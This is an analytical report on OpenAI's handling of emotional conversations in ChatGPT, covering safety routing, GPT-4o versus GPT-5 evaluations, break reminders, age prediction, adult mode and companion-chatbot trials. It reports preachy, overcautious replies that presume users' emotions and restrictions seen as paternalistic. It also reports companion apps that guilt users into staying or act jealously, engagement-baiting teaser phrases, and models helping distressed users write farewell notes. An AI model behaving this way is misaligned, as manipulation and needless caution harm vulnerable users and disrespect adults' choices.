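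In an automated test of difficult mental health conversations in the same report, the updated GPT-5 complied with the guidelines 92% of the time and the 15 August version 27%. For emotional reliance, the scores were 97% and 50%. OpenAI gave no GPT-4o score on these tests, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-4o or GPT-5 was safer in August. But the default model OpenAI moved people to that month did badly by the standards the company published in October, which makes it hard to defend the August withdrawal of GPT-4o as a safety measure.

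The most direct outside test came in March 2026. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, compared GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model, and GPT-5-mini, a small member of the GPT-5 family. A clinical psychologist wrote fourteen scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship, each with ten scripted messages from the user. Every model went through every scenario five times, which produced 2,100 replies. An automated judge, itself a language model, scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six dimensions. Three of them matter most here:

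| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | under 0.001 |

GPT-4o did worst early in a scenario about a minor who self-harms. As the child began to disclose the self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. GPT-5-mini did worse than GPT-4o with a user who had panic attacks, scoring 7.64 for advice safety against GPT-4o's 9.68, because it more readily gave advice that the scoring rules reserve for professionals.

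Keeman and Keeman go too far in concluding that users who mourned GPT-4o's empathy had misidentified what changed. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a warmer model to score higher, and a language model acting as judge may not detect differences that a devoted user would notice. The test also didn't include a companion with a name and a year of shared memories, which is what many of the protesters had lost. The small p-values also call for some caution, because five runs of the same script are not five independent conversations.

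The study is more convincing on crisis detection, because the difference is large in the most important cases. Its results agree with the clinicians' verdict on suicide and self-harm, and with a later evaluation by the nonprofit Transluce, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that leading models had become less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. Most would still help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user was plainly in distress, sometimes in the same reply that urged them to seek support.

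So there is a decent case for rerouting the messages from people in acute distress that OpenAI described on 2 September. The case is much weaker for messages from someone who is sad, affectionate or annoyed with their boss. Keeman and Keeman found that GPT-5-mini was no more empathetic in such conversations and gave somewhat riskier advice. But they tested the models directly, without ChatGPT's router, and most of these messages went to a model other than GPT-5-mini, so this evidence is only indirect. None of the studies followed the people whose messages OpenAI rerouted.

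### What remains of routing

In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. devicebase's *GPT-5.2 Instant is a fast yet powerful workhorse for everyday work* (2025), a copy of the release notes for 11 December, gives the purpose as "to maximize choice". WIRED reported other motives, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises. An unnamed source said that slow reasoning models had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, and OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat.

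The change also stopped ChatGPT from forwarding distressed messages to reasoning models on those plans. OpenAI justified this by saying GPT-5.2 Instant, the new default, scored better on safety tests. Free users probably lost less protection than the change suggests, since OpenAI had said in October that it was already sending most such messages to the Instant model. The router stayed in place for Plus and Pro, whose subscribers had complained that it overrode their choice of model.

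OpenAI then retired GPT-4o in February 2026, removing the choice that most of them had been defending. It is unclear whether OpenAI still reroutes emotional messages on paid plans. Its release notes up to August 2026 record no end to the practice. *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's current help page in late November, explains how ChatGPT may change models when someone reaches a usage limit, but does not mention emotional messages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes an off switch that came with a later model, but it controls switching between Instant and Thinking for complex tasks.

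OpenAI has meanwhile put more of the protection into the models themselves. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice danger that builds up over a conversation. It also introduces "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things a user said earlier. A separate model writes the notes, and ChatGPT can consult them in later chats. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. In OpenAI's own tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. People showed no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the notes.

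This approach covers less than the "sensitive and emotional topics" Turley described, and it avoids the abrupt change of voice. But it is harder to notice, because OpenAI describes no equivalent of the "Used GPT-5" label. A user may not know that something they said in an earlier chat has made the model more cautious.

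## "Treat adults like adults" and the dispute over reliance nudges

OpenAI also uses reliance nudges, which encourage people to take a break or turn to other people but don't block the conversation. They restrict users much less than safety routing does, but some people find them more insulting because they amount to a comment on how the user lives.

### The pop-up and the trained reply

OpenAI introduced the break reminder on 4 August 2025, three days before GPT-5. During a long session, ChatGPT would display a box headed "Just checking in", with the text "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI presented the feature as a way to keep users in control of their time and said it would go on adjusting when the reminders appeared. It didn't define a long session. As OpenAI described it, the reminder depended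 on how long people had been chatting rather than what they were discussing, so someone fixing a spreadsheet could get the same reminder as someone confiding in a companion.

The second kind of nudge is part of the model's reply. In an example OpenAI published in October 2025, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. In the recommended answer, ChatGPT thanks the user and says it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". It says that real people can surprise and challenge the user, and that "you deserve connection with others too". It ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier, which also keeps the conversation going. That question may be the most useful part of the answer, because a housebound person needs different help from someone who is frightened of people.

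On the same day, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. According to OpenAI, it has "root" level authority, which means neither developers nor users can override it. So a user can close the pop-up but can't, at least on paper, instruct the model to permanently stop raising the subject.

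OpenAI estimated that its October update led to about 80% fewer replies that broke its emotional reliance guidelines. The training evidently changed what the model wrote, but the estimate doesn't measure whether users then contacted friends.

### The adult principle, from promise to postponement

In an August 2025 post about attachment to GPT-4o, reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Altman wrote that the principle "treat adult users like adults" would sometimes include "pushing back on users to ensure they are getting what they really want". He described this as his current thinking, not company policy. He thought heavy reliance on ChatGPT was fine if people were moving towards their own goals and growing more satisfied with life over the years. He thought it was bad if they felt better after each chat while drifting away from their long-term well-being "(however they define it)",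 or if they wanted to use ChatGPT less and felt unable to.

A month later the emphasis had moved towards freedom. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that the model should engage in flirtatious talk if an adult asked for it and should help an adult write a story depicting a suicide, but should do neither for teenagers. OpenAI would estimate users' ages from their behaviour and apply the under-18 rules when in doubt.

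On 14 October, Altman conceded that OpenAI's caution had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He said the company had since mitigated the serious problems and could relax the restrictions in most cases. ChatGPT would act like a friend for users who wanted that, and verified adults would get erotica around December, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*. He replied to critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", as Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*. The company had already loosened its Model Spec that February, calling the change a move away from "AI paternalism".

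OpenAI introduced "Respect real-world ties" thirteen days after Altman's October promise. The two are compatible, since a chatbot can be friendly without encouraging people to give up their friends. But users who had taken Altman's post to mean that OpenAI would stop managing them got a new rule they could not switch off.

OpenAI introduced age prediction on 20 January 2026. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals used, which include account age, the times of day someone is active, their usage over time and their stated age. Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were stuck in the teenage version, and that many objected more to being misread and having to hand over more personal details than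 to the extra click.

OpenAI also began to accept that its models could be tiresome. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January, it promised to address "overly cautious or preachy responses". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026), published on 3 March, admitted that the previous model could seem "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. It said the new model would use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." In one example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The new model dropped the old model's opening assurance that the user was not broken, but still told them later in the answer that this was not a personal failure.

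After two delays, OpenAI postponed the planned adult mode indefinitely before the month ended, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Financial Times. Advisers had warned that sexually explicit chats could foster unhealthy attachments, and one spoke of a "sexy suicide coach". Engineers struggled to filter out illegal scenarios, and some investors saw little profit in the idea. Age prediction was also wrong about 10% of the time in internal tests. Mistaking a teenager for an adult is the more serious error, because it would have given the teenager access to erotica, whereas an adult taken for a teenager has to send in a selfie.

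OpenAI said it would first do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September 2026 the project still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### Soft or hard paternalism

The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the standard example of soft paternalism in 1859. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, you may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the danger and still wants to cross, stopping him for his own good is hard paternalism. By this test, the same measure can be soft or hard paternalism, depending on whether the user understands the risk and still wants to go ahead.

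| Measure | Can an adult avoid it? | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | Yes, with one click | Soft, and very mild |
| Trained reply about other people | They can ignore it but not turn it off | Soft if attachment has clouded their judgement, hard if they have thought it through |
| Routing messages that show acute distress | No | Soft |
| Routing messages that are merely emotional | No | Mostly hard |
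| Teenage limits on a misclassified adult | Yes, by proving their age | Not paternalistic towards the adult, since the aim is to protect minors |
| Retiring GPT-4o | No | Not paternalistic, if OpenAI's commercial reasons were the real ones |
| Withholding adult mode | No | Hard so far as the reason is adults' own attachment, otherwise not paternalistic |

The last row needs a qualification, because a company that declines to sell something leaves people free to buy it elsewhere, and smaller firms already sell erotic chatbots. Routing interferes more, because it changes a conversation that a subscriber has chosen and paid for.

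### The arguments over nudges

Many users feel that ChatGPT treats healthy adults as patients. Entrepreneur reports that some cancelled their subscriptions over the therapeutic tone. One of them said that in all of history "no one has ever calmed down" because somebody told them to. OpenAI's own figures partly support these users. The company found signs of heightened attachment in so few people that a widely sent nudge will mostly reach those who don't need it.

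The usual defense is that people can dismiss a nudge. This is a good answer for the pop-up, which also implies no diagnosis because it depends only on time. It works less well for a trained reply, which replaces what the user wanted, and "take a breath" does imply that the user is panicking. OpenAI largely conceded the point when it changed the tone in March.

A different objection is that the sample reply assumes better company is available. Some people have nobody to call, and others have considered the company available to them and turned it down. Pataranutaporn and colleagues quote a member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI who compared choosing an AI partner over a man to choosing "filet mignon over a wrinkled gas station hotdog". Another member still saw friends but thought romance with people wasn't "worth the risk of being hurt".

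However, attachment to a chatbot may make human company less appealing. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, one woman said that talking to her companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. The researchers suggest that a partner who is always available and accommodating can make ordinary compromise feel less worthwhile. Interviews can't show which came first, though, and dissatisfaction with a relationship could also make a chatbot more attractive. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), nearly all the users of the companion app Replika said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed, and many rejected the idea that they had to choose. They would probably agree with OpenAI's sample reply but might find it unnecessary.

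The nudges may also be meant to protect OpenAI in court. The company's answer to the Raine lawsuit pointed to the chatbot's advice to seek help, and The Next Web reports that in March 2026 OpenAI listed such lawsuits among the main risks to its business. But the break reminder came before the Raines sued, and a measure that is useful in court can still help people.

The technology columnist Mike Elgan argues that OpenAI also has a financial reason to encourage attachment, because people in love with a chatbot use it more and don't switch to a rival. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) points out that OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-4o had warned that people find a model more appealing when it remembers what they tell it, but may come to depend on it too much.

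OpenAI's pop-up looks rather decent next to some companion apps, which show what a company can do if it follows that incentive. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested farewell messages taken from an audit of real apps, including "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The sixteen young adults in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that coaxed them to stay and behaved jealously.

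A break reminder need not hurt OpenAI much, though, because someone who takes a break tonight can come back tomorrow, and the company said in August 2025 that it looked at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. ChatGPT also used some tricks for holding attention. On 16 March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which encourage the user to send another message.

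The most serious objection is that nudges could hurt lonely people. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo make this case about a similar measure, reminders that a chatbot isn't human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their February 2026 opinion paper. They argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to, and that many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. A reminder might therefore encourage confiding and deepen attachment. It might also make an isolated person feel more alone or, in the worst case, want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. A young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message.

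The evidence that these reminders don't work is stronger than the evidence that they do harm. Several studies have found that people form strong attachments while fully aware that the companion is software, which undermines the idea that a reminder would prevent attachment. The claim that reminders could raise the risk of suicide rests on a plausible mechanism and a terrible case, not on a study comparing people who got reminders with people who didn't. The researchers call for more study of when to send reminders and when to withhold them. OpenAI's sample reply, which tells the user they deserve connection, could similarly hurt someone with no friends.

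Legislators have already mandated reminders without waiting for that research. New York's 2025 law on AI companions requires operators to tell users at least every three hours that they aren't communicating with a human. California's SB 243 requires a reminder every three hours, including a suggestion to take a break, only for users the operator knows to be minors.

Finally, users may know their own interests better than OpenAI does. In a Reddit post about losing GPT-4o, one user wrote that the model had helped them "through anxiety, depression, and some of the darkest periods of my life." The post, quoted in Platformer, drew 10,000 upvotes. A stranger at OpenAI probably knows nothing about that person's life that would outweigh their own account.

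The counterargument is that the product helps form users' preferences. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment that varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users. Relationship-seeking versions produced more attachment, including a wish to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, even as people enjoyed the conversations less over time. The effect peaked at a moderate setting. Wanting to return is therefore an imperfect sign that the conversations are good for someone. The researchers add that growing attachment and fading novelty are also normal in healthy human relationships.

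This argument also counts against nudges, since OpenAI designs those too. If OpenAI's influence is a reason to distrust a user's fondness for ChatGPT, it is also a reason to distrust a wish for a break that follows a pop-up. The solution is to let people decide in advance, while calm, what they want the software to do later. OpenAI took a small step in this direction in February 2026, when *An update on our mental health-related work* announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT can notify when they may need support. Because the user chooses it, the feature isn't paternalistic in the way an automatic nudge is.

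### Trials of chatbots, but not of nudges

The best-known trial, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

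In the trial, participants who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Critics of ChatGPT often cite this result, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. They averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, so the trial is a poor guide to the effects on someone who talks to a companion all evening.

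The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable. In these, people assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Steering people away from personal conversation might therefore not reduce dependence.

In the trial's text version, software classified about 23% of GPT-4o's messages as reminding people of the value of human connection, a higher share than in either voice version. Yet text users ended up more dependent than voice users who spent the same amount of time. Text and speech differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the reminders failed, only that a model can give them fairly often without its users becoming less dependent than others.

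In a smaller trial, 183 people either chatted daily with a companion bot or played word games for three weeks. The bot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that four weeks after the study, 22% of the chatbot group had gone back to their task, against 62% of the word-game group, so the bot was less habit-forming than word games for people who had not sought out a companion. The few who become deeply attached could still be at risk, because harm to them would barely change the average across assigned users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds the evidence mixed, with some studies linking heavy companion use to loneliness and others finding relief or no effect.

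No published trial appears to test the nudges themselves, so claims that they protect or hurt people are guesses. The nearest research, *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), studied small obstacles meant to make people think for themselves, explicitly not to discourage use. A proper test would show break reminders to a random half of willing adults and compare the two groups' loneliness, sleep and time with other people some months later. OpenAI could run such a trial more easily than anyone else.

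### Adults who want the teenage version

Some critics think OpenAI protects adults too little. On 18 August 2026, the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, which applies automatically to anyone OpenAI believes is under 18. The model must not use romantic language, call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings. Break reminders appear more often and stress that ChatGPT is an AI (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). Elgan calls the launch an admission of guilt, arguing that OpenAI knows which features cause attachment and can turn them off, but leaves them on for adults because adults pay.

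Elgan draws this conclusion too quickly. A company can reasonably think that teenagers should not have chatbot girlfriends but that adults may decide for themselves, just as a cinema can turn children away from a film without admitting that it harms adults. But Elgan has identified a real gap, since some adults would like a ChatGPT that never acts like a friend. OpenAI could let them turn on the teenage limits for themselves, which would fit the principle of treating adults like adults better than imposing the limits on every adult or offering them to none.

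They might not get what they hoped for. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, October 2026) reported that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, had tested the teenage version and found that its guardrails were not working as promised.
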